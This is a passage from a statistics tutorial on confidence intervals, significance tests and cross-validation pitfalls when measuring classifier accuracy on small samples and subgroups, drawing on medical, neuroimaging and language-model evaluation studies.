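For 18 correct answers out of 20, the interval is 69.9% to 97.2%. It extends further below the measured 90% than above it because the standard error is 10.3 points at a true accuracy of 69.9% but 3.7 points at 97.2%. Its centre is 83.6%, about the accuracy you would get by adding two correct and two wrong answers.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which 18 or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which 18 or fewer would have that probability. The interval runs from 68.3% to 98.8%.

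An interval method's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which its interval contains the true value. A good 95% method should have coverage close to 95% and, subject to that, the narrowest possible intervals. The table gives each method's coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution, for 20 test cases and a true accuracy of 90%.

| Method | Interval for 18 of 20 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 90% |
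|---|---|---|
| Wald | 76.9% to 103.1% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 95.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% | 98.9% |

The Wald interval's coverage can fall as the sample grows. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates it for many sample sizes and true proportions. At a true proportion of 0.5, where the normal approximation should work best, coverage is 95.9% with 20 cases and 91.9% with 40. At a true error rate of 0.5%, it is 94.5% with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. This drop occurs because about 15% of tests produce exactly one error, and the interval from such a test includes 0.5% with 591 cases but ends just below it with 592.

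Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule its coverage can be as low as 87.5%, even in very large samples. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval. For 18 correct out of 20, the Jeffreys interval is 71.6% to 97.9%. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", though its coverage never falls below 95%.

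That guarantee has some value for very accurate classifiers, where the Wilson interval's coverage can fall well below its nominal level. With 20 cases and a true accuracy of 99.12%, the chance of at least one error is 16%. Even one error puts the top of the Wilson interval at 99.11%, just below the true accuracy, so the interval contains the true accuracy only 84% of the time.

### The same accuracy in larger tests

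A measured accuracy of 90% means very different things at different sizes. These are Wilson intervals:

| Correct | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% | 38.6 |
| 18 of 20 | 69.9% to 97.2% | 27.3 |
| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 11.9 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 |

With ten times as many cases, the interval is about 3.2 (√10) times narrower. If a classifier is tested on ten cases and gets nine right, its true accuracy could still be 60%.

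For sensitivity, n is the number of positives. In the intensive care study by Al Noman and colleagues, sensitivity was 2 out of 5 for Black women with neither Medicaid nor Medicare, which gives an interval of 12% to 77%. For Black women on Medicare it was 17 out of 18, which gives an interval of 74% to 99%. Judging whether the two sensitivities differ requires a separate interval for the difference between them.

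All these intervals assume independent cases. If some people contribute several records, n should be the effective sample size, which makes the intervals wider.

### Perfect and near-perfect scores

If a classifier gets 10 out of 10 cases right, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means that the classifier never makes a mistake, which ten cases cannot show. The interval has no width because the standard error uses p̂ to estimate the variation in the population, and a sample without errors has no variation.

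This explains most of the Wald interval's poor coverage in the first table. At a true accuracy of 90%, 12.2% of tests with 20 cases are perfect, and the interval misses the true accuracy in all of them. At 95%, the share of perfect tests rises to 36%, so coverage cannot exceed 64%. For any fixed number of cases, coverage falls towards zero as the true accuracy approaches 100%.

When a test has only a few errors, the Wald interval has the opposite problem and extends above 100%. This happens whenever the measured error rate is positive but below z²/(n + z²). In any test with 14 or more cases, that means exactly one, two or three errors.

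A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% gets 10 out of 10 cases right 35% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% does so 11% of the time. At a true accuracy of 74.1%, the probability falls to 5%, so after 10 correct answers out of 10 we can say with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 74%. The two-sided 95% intervals have somewhat lower limits, 72.2% for Wilson and 69.2% for Clopper–Pearson, because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

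By the rule of three, the highest plausible error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n. The rule is slightly pessimistic for ten cases (30% instead of 25.9%) and accurate from about 30 upwards. Even with no errors, it takes 59 cases to support a claim of at least 95% accuracy, and 299 for at least 99%.

### Simulations for language-model tests

The same problem occurs in tests of large language models. Developers of these tests increasingly write small sets of difficult, specialised questions. When they report uncertainty at all, they mostly use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. For right-or-wrong answers, this gives the Wald interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred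 questions. They found zero-width intervals and intervals extending past 100% in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

A simulation measured coverage using 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1, with 200 simulated tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Wald intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so less often at every size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

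Much of this shortfall follows from the design of the simulation, which makes all true accuracies equally likely. Every score from 0 to N is then equally likely too, so the chance of scoring 0 or N is 2/(N + 1). At either of these scores, the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. This happens in 50% of tests with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. The shortfall would be smaller on a benchmark where no model gets every question right or every question wrong, and larger for a subgroup on which a classifier is 95% accurate.

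Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals both had close to the right coverage at all four sizes. A 95% credible interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the test results and a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each accuracy was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that treats all accuracies as equally plausible. With this prior, 18 correct out of 20 gives an interval of 69.6% to 97.0%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

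Credible intervals can be criticised for depending on an arbitrary prior. They were wider than necessary when the simulated accuracies clustered in a narrow range, but this problem faded quickly with more data. Bowyer and colleagues agree that central-limit intervals work well enough in large samples, but point out that the alternatives do no worse there and that nobody can say in advance exactly how large a sample must be for central-limit intervals to work.

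They also simulated questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, just as several records can come from one patient. Intervals that ignored the clusters did badly in small samples, and so did the standard correction for clustering. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage throughout.

### The bootstrap

Many measures, such as AUC, have no formula as simple as Wilson's. For these, analysts often use the bootstrap, which treats the test set as if it were the population. A computer draws n cases from the test set at random, putting each back before drawing the next, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the measure on this resample and repeats the process thousands of times. In the most common version, the percentile bootstrap, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile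 of the results.

Resampling cannot add cases that the test set lacks. If the classifier got 10 out of 10 right, every resample is also perfect and the interval again has zero width. For 18 out of 20, the percentile bootstrap gives 75% to 100%, closer to Wald than to Wilson. More resamples make the calculation more exact but add no information about the classifier. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per test, and coverage was still well below its target in small samples.

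Very small groups also allow few different resamples. Ignoring order, six scores can produce only 462 if all are distinct and 210 if two are equal. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), which covers credit-risk models tested on few defaulting borrowers, warns that bootstrap intervals for AUC become less reliable when the rarer class has six or fewer cases or contains ties. The median subgroup in the intensive care study had five deaths.

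A resample may also contain no positives, which leaves the AUC undefined. With one positive among 20 cases, this happens in 36% of resamples. Discarding those resamples would change the population that the rest represent. When there are few cases, the *meval* toolbox instead resamples positives and negatives separately, so both classes always appear and the AUC can be computed. But if the subgroup has only one positive, that person appears in every resample, so the interval contains no information about how the classifier would score other positives.

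DeLong's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC, also has very poor coverage in small samples and when the measured AUC is 1. In groups of 50 or fewer and when the measured AUC is 1, *meval* instead uses a method by Robert Newcombe.

Adding a few imaginary cases to a small sample can make its confidence interval more likely to contain the true value. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* tested this on the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. The simulated populations had 10% positives. With 30 to 100 cases, intervals from the ordinary percentile bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage. Adding one true positive, one false negative, one false positive and one true negative raised the coverage.

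No single minimum sample size works for every measure. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 tasks with real medical images, using 19 trained models for each task. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure, the task and the way of averaging.

### Comparing groups of unequal size

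Small groups can also mislead because few scores are possible. With six cases, the measured accuracy must be 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% can never score 90%. Suppose an auditor flags every subgroup with a measured accuracy below 85%, and the true accuracy is 90% everywhere. In a group of six, one error triggers a flag, so the chance of a false alarm is 47%. In a group of seven, one error leaves the accuracy at 85.7%, so a flag requires two errors and the chance drops to 15%. In a group of 600, the chance is below one in 1,000.

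In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) call these jumps jaggedness and study them in 21 measures. The counts of the four outcomes form a table called a confusion matrix. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 possible matrices for n cases, which gives 84 for six cases, 1,771 for 20 and 176,851 for 100. Sensitivity is undefined in n + 1 of them, or 7 of the 84 for six cases. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predictions and outcomes, is undefined in 4n, or 24 of the 84.

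These counts understate the practical problem when positives are rare, because the matrices are not equally likely. At a readmission rate of 9%, there is a 57% chance that six patients include no positives, although only 7 of the 84 matrices (8%) have none.

Averaged over many tests, measured accuracy equals true accuracy at every sample size n, so the effect the paper describes as bias induced by sample size is not bias in the usual statistical sense. However, the spread of the scores and the set of possible scores change with n, so a fixed threshold affects groups of different sizes differently.

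Briscoe and colleagues propose two remedies. One, the MATCH test (Metric Alignment Trial for Checking Homogeneity), calculates how unusual a group's score would be if the group had the same true rates as a larger reference group. In their example, the reference accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 scores 80%. A group with a true accuracy of 75% would score 80% or less about 90% of the time, so the score is somewhat high but not remarkable. If the reference accuracy were 90%, a group of 6 would have an 11% probability of scoring 4 out of 6 or worse. For sensitivity and similar ratios, the test also averages over the number of positives that the group might have had.

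For accuracy, this is an ordinary binomial test under a different name, and it treats the reference rate as exactly known. That is reasonable when the reference group has thousands of cases but not when it has 50. The paper lists uncertainty in the reference rates as future work.

The other remedy, Cross-Prior Smoothing, changes the estimate. It adds λ imaginary cases to the group's confusion matrix, divided among the four outcomes in the same proportions as in the reference group, which normally consists of everyone else. The smoothed share of each outcome is

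(count + λ × reference share) / (n + λ)

Suppose a classifier gets 4 out of 6 right in a subgroup and 90% right elsewhere. With λ = 10, the smoothed accuracy is (4 + 9)/16, or 81%, instead of 67%. In a group of 600, the adjustment would be negligible. Smoothing also produces a sensitivity estimate for a group with no positives, although that estimate comes entirely from people outside the group.

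The experiments used data on COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in American courts, and a random forest that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Across ten comparisons between a group and its reference, Briscoe and colleagues drew a million random samples at each size from 5 to 150 and measured how far each estimate was from the score on the whole group. Smoothing reduced the mean squared error for all 15 measures. Values of λ between 5 and 20 worked well, while 40 or more tended to do worse than 10. Adding one case to each outcome without using a reference group gave inconsistent results, sometimes worse than no smoothing. Briscoe and colleagues recommend a reference group of at least 100.

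The gain depends on the groups being fairly similar, as they were in these data. Even for Black defendants in COMPAS, a group the researchers chose as a hard case, accuracy was 62% against 70% for everyone else. From the paper's formulas for bias and variance, smoothing a group's accuracy reduces its mean squared error only if

(gap between the group and the reference)² < p(1 − p) × (2/λ + 1/n)

With six cases, λ = 10 and a true accuracy of 70%, smoothing reduces the typical error as long as the reference accuracy is less than about 28 points from the true one. If the reference accuracy is 90%, the typical error falls from 18.7 points to 14.3. But the smoothed accuracy then averages 82.5%, so the true gap of 20 points looks like 7.5 on average. An auditor looking for groups that a classifier serves badly could easily overlook this group.

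## When is a subgroup's accuracy better than chance?

A confidence interval gives the plausible values of a classifier's true accuracy. To judge whether those values are good, we need to compare them with the accuracy of predictions that ignore the features. With two equally common classes, that accuracy is 50%. It is higher when one class is more common, because a rule that always predicts that class is right whenever it occurs. This rule's accuracy is the majority baseline. In the hospital data, about 9% of patients returned within 30 days, so predicting "no readmission" for everyone is about 91% accurate.

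Each subgroup needs its own baseline. Suppose 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients return, and a classifier is 90% accurate in both groups. Always predicting that a patient won't return would be 95% accurate for the younger patients and 80% accurate for the older ones, so the classifier is better than the baseline only for the older patients.

### An exact test against the baseline

The exact binomial test calculates how often a classifier whose true accuracy equals the baseline b would get k or more of n independent cases right:

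p = Σ C(n, i) × bⁱ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

With balanced classes and 20 test cases, the probability of getting 15 or more right by chance is 0.02, and the probability of getting 14 or more right is 0.06. An accuracy of 75% is therefore significant at the usual 5% threshold, and 70% is not. But if 80% of the cases share one class, the p-value is 0.21 for 18 correct answers and 0.07 for 19, so only a perfect score would be significant.

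The table shows the smallest number of correct answers that is significant at the 5% level.

| Test cases | Baseline 50% | Baseline 80% | Baseline 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | none | none |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | none |
| 50 | 32 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 59 | 87 | 96 |

When the baseline is 91%, even a perfect score on fewer than 32 test cases is not significantly better than the baseline. Nearly half of the hospital subgroups had fewer than 25 patients, so at that readmission rate no classifier could have significantly beaten the baseline on them. For the 124 women over 80 in a test set containing one-fifth of the data, a classifier would need 119 correct answers, or 96%.

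This test treats the baseline as exactly known, although analysts often have to estimate it from the same few cases. A sign test avoids this problem. The classifier and the majority rule disagree only when the classifier predicts the rarer class, and each of those predictions is either a gain over the rule or a loss. If the classifier were no more accurate than the rule, gains and losses would be equally likely. Four gains without a loss give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.06, and five give 1/32, or 0.03. To beat the baseline at the 0.05 significance level, a classifier must therefore correctly identify at least five cases of the rarer class, however large the subgroup is. The median subgroup in the intensive care study by Al Noman and colleagues had five deaths in the test set, so a model would have to predict all five without a false alarm.

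Accuracy may be the wrong measure for such a model, since missing a death is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives that the classifier gets right), weights the two classes equally. Always predicting the same class gives a balanced accuracy of 50% in every subgroup, so the baseline no longer varies. But half of the measure depends on the rarer class, which may have only a few members.

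### A subgroup with one treatment failure

Trigeminal neuralgia is a severe facial pain that surgeons can often relieve by moving a blood vessel away from a nerve. In *Preoperative MRI features for predicting microvascular decompression outcomes in trigeminal neuralgia*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether this operation would succeed. It succeeded for 93 of 99 patients. They conclude that such models can accurately predict the outcome. Their best model had an AUC of 0.847 and an accuracy of 82.3%, which is lower than the 93.9% they would have got by predicting success for everyone.

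They also report results for nine subgroups, splitting by one attribute at a time. In all nine, the model's accuracy is about 10 to 12 points below the success rate, which is the majority baseline. These are the three subgroups by duration of symptoms:

| Duration of symptoms | Patients | Success rate | Model's accuracy | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 28 | 96.4% | 85.7% | 0.892 (0.758 to 1.000) |
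| 2 to 5 years | 45 | 93.3% | 82.2% | 0.845 (0.710 to 0.955) |
| Over 5 years | 27 | 88.9% | 77.8% | 0.823 (0.658 to 0.968) |

The subgroup with the highest AUC provides the least information. A success rate of 96.4% among 28 patients means 27 successes and one failure. The AUC is therefore the share of the 27 successful patients to whom the model gave a better score than the one failed patient, about 24 of 27. If the scores were random, the failed patient would be equally likely to have any of the 28 ranks and would be among the lowest four 14% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.14. The interval's lower limit is nevertheless far above 0.5, because the interval comes from a bootstrap, which cannot add a second failed patient. The lowest possible p-value, with the failed patient ranked last, is 1/28, or 0.036.

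The paper's counts also conflict. The text reports six failures, but the subgroup success rates imply a total of seven for each attribute, perhaps because the patient who was lost to follow-up counted as a failure. The confusion matrix contains 105 cases and 16 failures, both more than the study had.

Chen and colleagues describe the subgroup results as exploratory and warn about overfitting, since the model used 12 predictors for 6 failures. The low accuracy is also partly deliberate, because they chose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which allows many wrong predictions of failure to catch the real failures. The reported sensitivity of 78.6% and specificity of 87.5% give a balanced accuracy of 83%, so the model may well do better than chance in the whole sample. In the subgroup of 28, however, the specificity is either 0% or 100%, depending on one patient.

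### Why cross-validation breaks the binomial test

The binomial test assumes that one fixed classifier predicts cases it has never seen. Cross-validation instead uses several classifiers trained on overlapping data. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two classifiers share eight-ninths of their training cases. One unusual patient can therefore change the predictions for many others. The predictions are no longer independent, and the variance of the number of correct answers is not np(1 − p).

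Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) measured the consequences in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each design, with 30, 50 or 100 cases. The features and labels were random, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant accuracy in 5% of the datasets. The permutation test in the last column compares the accuracy with results from shuffled labels.

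| Cross-validation design | False alarms, binomial test | False alarms, permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (each case is its own fold) | 8–10% | 4% |
| Ten-fold, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| Five-fold, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| Two-fold, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test is too lenient for leave-one-out and too strict for repeated two-fold cross-validation, where averaging over many random splits reduces the variance. Its false alarm rate also depends on the number of features, so no single correction would fix it for every design. With leave-one-out, 100 cases and a support vector machine (a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap), the rate fell from 13% with 40 features to 2% with 10,000.

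The choice of test changed the results for real patients. In an earlier experiment, 16 people with severe brain damage tried to answer questions by concentrating on one of four spoken words while a computer classified their brain signals. Success would be evidence that a patient could follow a command. Guessing is right 25% of the time, and by the binomial test an accuracy of 50% in 14 trials is significant. Three patients reached that level, two with 50% and one with 57%. When Noirhomme and colleagues used permutation tests, only the 57% result remained significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing 16 people. With repeated two-fold cross-validation, one patient's accuracy dropped from 50% to 6%.

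Repeating cross-validation with new random splits makes the estimate more stable, but it doesn't add people to the subgroup. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes a simulation with 15 blocks of brain scans per condition and no real signal. A binomial test with n = 15 found no significant results in 1,000 datasets, although about 50 false positives would be expected. Testing each block ten times and counting every repeat as a separate case greatly overstated the significance.

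The same mistake affects comparisons of two classifiers. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues made pairs of equally good classifiers by adding a random vector to a fitted model's coefficients for one and subtracting it for the other. They then applied a paired t-test to the accuracies from all folds and repeats. The p-value should not depend on how often the analyst reshuffles the same people, but in brain scans of children, running the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant differences by 49 percentage points on average. A corrected t-test reduced the problem but did not remove it. Some of the significant differences may have been real, because one classifier in a pair could happen to suit the data better.

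### How large are the errors?

In *Cross-validation failure* (2017), Varoquaux estimates how much a cross-validated accuracy typically differs from the accuracy on new data. He trained classifiers on simulated data, compared their cross-validated accuracies with their accuracies on 10,000 new cases, and checked the results against real brain-imaging data. The ranges in the table contain about 90% of the errors. The last column shows the binomial error alone, at a true accuracy of 75%.

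| Cases | Cross-validation error, points | Binomial error alone, points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±7 |
| 300 | ±6 | ±4 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 |

Most of the error in accuracy estimates from small samples is sampling error, which no cross-validation scheme can remove. Varoquaux adds that the errors can be larger when the observations are correlated or the classifier is unstable. Many researchers judge the uncertainty by how much the accuracy varies between folds, but in his simulations, error bars calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

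This extra error probably matters most for a stratified classifier, because each person makes up a noticeable share of its small training set. If a pooled classifier trains on 4,000 of 5,000 patients, changing the fold barely changes its rule. The binomial test should then be a fair approximation for a subgroup, as long as each record comes from a different person.

Errors of this size explain how Combrisson and Jerbi got accuracies of 70% or more in 2015 when they trained several kinds of classifier on small two-class samples of random numbers. The result attracted attention in neuroscience. According to Discover's *Machine Learning*, they concluded that researchers should replace the theoretical chance level with thresholds that depend on sample size.

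The simulated accuracies scattered about equally above and below 50%, as we would expect from guessing. Someone who flips a coin for ten cases gets at least seven right 17% of the time. For 100 cases, the chance of getting at least 70 right is about 1 in 25,000. The simulations are a good reason to run a significance test, as careful researchers already did, but not to think that the chance level is higher in small samples. *Statistics for MVPA*, Hebart's lecture slides on classifying brain scans, lists that belief as a common misunderstanding. Cross-validation changes only the spread of the accuracies, and their average stays at chance.

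### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates that spread from the data themselves. Mukherjee, Golland and Panchenko (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, proposed it for studies with thousands of features and only tens of people. It works as follows:

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels among the cases. This keeps the features and the class sizes but destroys any relationship between features and labels.
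3. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including any selection of features and settings, and record the accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, usually about 1,000.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p is never zero. *Spectral and Directed Connectivity EEG Markers for Classifying Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) follows this procedure in full, with 1,000 shuffles for each of three models. The computing time discourages some researchers, since one test with 100 cases, leave-one-out and 999 shuffles requires training 100,000 classifiers. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study of controlling computers with brain signals, shuffled labels for only one of its analyses and used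 binomial thresholds for the rest. But a simple classifier trains quickly on a small subgroup, so computing time is rarely a good reason to avoid shuffling there.

Hebart warns that shuffling only the training labels or only the test labels, or reshuffling in every fold, can make the permutation test invalid. The test also assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every rearrangement would be equally likely if the features carried no information. If each patient has several records with the same diagnosis, shuffling the records' labels separately violates this assumption. The analyst should instead shuffle diagnoses between patients, so that all of a patient's records receive the same one.

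A very small subgroup may have too few possible arrangements of labels for any result to be significant. Six cases with one positive can be labelled in only six ways, so p cannot be below 1/6. With three positives, they can be labelled in 20 ways, and the smallest possible p is 0.05.

Even with more cases, the test often has little power. Mukherjee and colleagues classified 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 50 healthy people by the thickness of their cerebral cortex. When they trained on 50 people, the accuracy was 70% or 71% whether they tested on 10, 20 or 40 others, but the p-value fell from 0.19 to 0.08 to 0.03. Training on more people improved the classifier but left fewer for testing. When they tested on everyone not used for training, the p-value was lowest (0.02) with half of the people in each set.

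A small p-value is evidence that the features and labels are related in a way this kind of classifier can learn. It does not show that the measured accuracy is close to the true one. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the test assumes the sample represents the population and gives no guarantee about the error rate on new cases. A small p-value also does not show why the features and labels are related. If a hospital scanned most of its sicker patients on one machine, a classifier could get a small p-value by learning to recognise the machine.

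A classifier can also pass a permutation test without beating the majority baseline. Suppose 80% of cases belong to one class, and a classifier trained on shuffled labels predicts that class for a random 80% of cases. It will be right about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. In a large enough sample, a classifier trained on the real labels with an accuracy of 78% would be highly significant, although always predicting the common class would be 80% accurate. Analysts who want to claim a practical benefit need to compare the accuracy with the baseline as well.

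### Tuning on the test folds

Most classifiers have settings that training does not determine, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Analysts often try several values, cross-validate each, and keep the one with the highest accuracy. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but the highest accuracy overestimates future performance because it is partly due to luck. If ten classifiers that are no better than chance are each tested on 20 balanced cases, with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is 19%, compared with 2% for a single classifier.

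Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect on simulated datasets, each with 40 patients, 20 per class, and 6,000 features of pure noise, so the true error rate was 50%. When they tuned one setting of a simple classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, the cross-validated error rate at the best value averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%.

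Nested cross-validation solves this problem by keeping the test cases out of the tuning. An outer loop sets aside one fold. An inner loop runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining cases to choose the settings, and the analyst trains a classifier with those settings on the same cases. The classifier then predicts the fold that was set aside. The analyst repeats the whole process for each outer fold, so the settings may differ between folds. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea, though not the name, to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who published it in 1974.

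In Varma and Simon's simulation on pure noise, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2%, slightly above the true error of 50%. They attribute this to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but one more case of pure noise would not help any classifier. A more likely cause is that the two classes were equal in size, so leaving out one case made the other class more common in the training data, which biased the prediction towards the wrong answer.

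Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, extended these simulations to samples of 20 to 1,000 cases, with 50 noise features. They used two classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with its own method of selecting the most useful features. The designs differed in which steps used the test cases:

| Steps that used all the data, including test cases | Result on pure noise |
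|---|---|
| Feature selection and tuning | Well above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 cases |
| Feature selection only | Significantly above 50% at every sample size |
| Tuning only | Above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression |
| Neither (nested cross-validation or a separate test set) | No significant difference from 50% at 96.5% of sample sizes |

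Selecting features on all the data biased the accuracy estimates far more than tuning did. With 50 noise features and few cases, some features will differ between the classes by chance, and if the test cases were used to select them, they will differ in the test cases too. The bias grew with the ratio of features to cases, which is highest in small subgroups.

Vabalas and colleagues' conclusion that K-fold cross-validation is strongly biased applies to the design in the table's first row, where they selected features and settings on the full dataset before cross-validating. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation has no such upward bias if the analyst fixes the settings in advance and selects any features within each training set. The results also help to explain Combrisson and Jerbi's noise experiment. A small sample spreads accuracies on both sides of 50%, whereas leakage from the test cases raises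 the average.

In another simulation, 10 of the 50 features really differed between the classes. With nested cross-validation, accuracy rose as the sample grew and levelled off at about 77% at around 700 cases. The leaky design often gave 100% with fewer than 60 cases. A perfect score in a small subgroup may therefore be a reason to check how the researchers selected their features.

Nested cross-validation protects only against choices made inside its loops. Varoquaux used brain scans of one person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session so the true accuracy should be 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and image smoothing. The accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the highest was 71% with only four. A researcher who tried these combinations and published only the best would report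 a false discovery, even if each analysis was correct by itself.

Published accuracies suggest that such problems are common. Vabalas and colleagues surveyed 55 studies that used classifiers to identify autistic people, with a median of 80 participants. The correlation between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70, so smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, even though their classifiers had less data to learn from. Varoquaux found a similar decline in several reviews of brain-imaging studies. Leakage could cause this pattern, but journals could also cause it by publishing small studies only when the accuracy is high. Larger studies may also recruit more varied participants, who are harder to classify.

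## When do two subgroups really differ in accuracy?

A classifier can be significantly better than chance in one subgroup and not in another even when it is equally accurate in both. Suppose the classes are balanced, and the classifier gets 70 of 100 younger women and 7 of 10 older women right. The p-values against a 50% baseline are about 0.00004 and 0.17. They differ only because the groups differ in size, so they are not evidence that the classifier works for younger women but not for older ones.

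### Why two p-values are not a comparison

The mistake is harder to notice when the estimates differ as well. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only about one standard error from zero.

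Two effects can also differ even when their p-values are equal. In an example by Greenland and colleagues, the effect is 3 with a standard error of 1 in one experiment, and 12 with a standard error of 4 in another. Both p-values are 0.003, but a test of the difference between the effects gives p = 0.03.

Testing two subgroups separately often gives one significant result and one non-significant result, even when the subgroups don't differ. If two tests each have 80% power to detect the same true effect, exactly one will be significant 32% of the time. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* describes a simulated trial with two groups of 30 from the same population, in which both groups improve by half a standard deviation. A separate before-and-after test in each group has about 75% power, so in about 37% of such trials only one group's improvement is statistically significant.

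Researchers often make the error of comparing two groups' p-values instead of testing whether the groups differ. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that gave a treatment to both sexes, and found that only 29% of the analyses tested directly whether the effects differed. In the rest, the most common method was to note that the p-value was below 0.05 for one sex but not for the other.

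### Why overlapping intervals do not show equality

Overlapping confidence intervals can mislead in a similar way. In the intensive care study by Al Noman and colleagues, the Wilson intervals for the model's sensitivity were 12% to 77% for Black women with neither Medicaid nor Medicare, and 74% to 99% for those on Medicare. These intervals overlap, but the difference is significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, explained below.

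Suppose two estimates have the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are more than 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a difference of 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s is significant at the 5% level. Differences between 2.77s and 3.92s are therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

Requiring 95% intervals to separate is a much stricter test than it seems, with a false alarm rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of 10,000 comparisons between samples from the same population. Intervals of 84% overlapped in 95.4%, so checking them for overlap comes closest to an ordinary test at the 5% level. This shortcut works only when the two standard errors are similar, which is unlikely if one group is much smaller.

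Greenland and colleagues note that, if the intervals and the test use the same assumptions, the difference between two subgroups is significant when their 95% intervals do not overlap, and not significant when one interval contains the other group's estimate. In all other cases, the analyst has to test the difference directly.

### Two separate groups

Fisher's exact test compares two proportions from different people. These are the counts for the two sensitivities:

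| Black women who died | Predicted | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Medicaid nor Medicare | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Medicare | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 19 | 4 | 23 |

If insurance made no difference to the model's errors, the four missed deaths would be a random choice from the 23, with C(23, 4) = 8,855 possible choices. Exactly three of the misses fall in the group of five in C(5, 3) × 18 = 180 of these choices, and all four do in another 5. The p-value is therefore 185/8,855, or 0.021. A two-sided test gives the same value, because no result in the other direction is as improbable.

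This result is fragile. One more correct prediction in the group of five would raise the p-value from 0.021 to 0.11. The two groups also stand out among 30 subgroups, so the p-value would need a correction for multiple testing.

Fisher's test is conservative in small samples because few tables are possible, so the p-value changes in large steps. The mid-p version subtracts half the probability of the observed table from the p-value, which gives 95/8,855, or 0.011. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), this version has excellent power and rarely exceeds its stated false alarm rate, and then only slightly.

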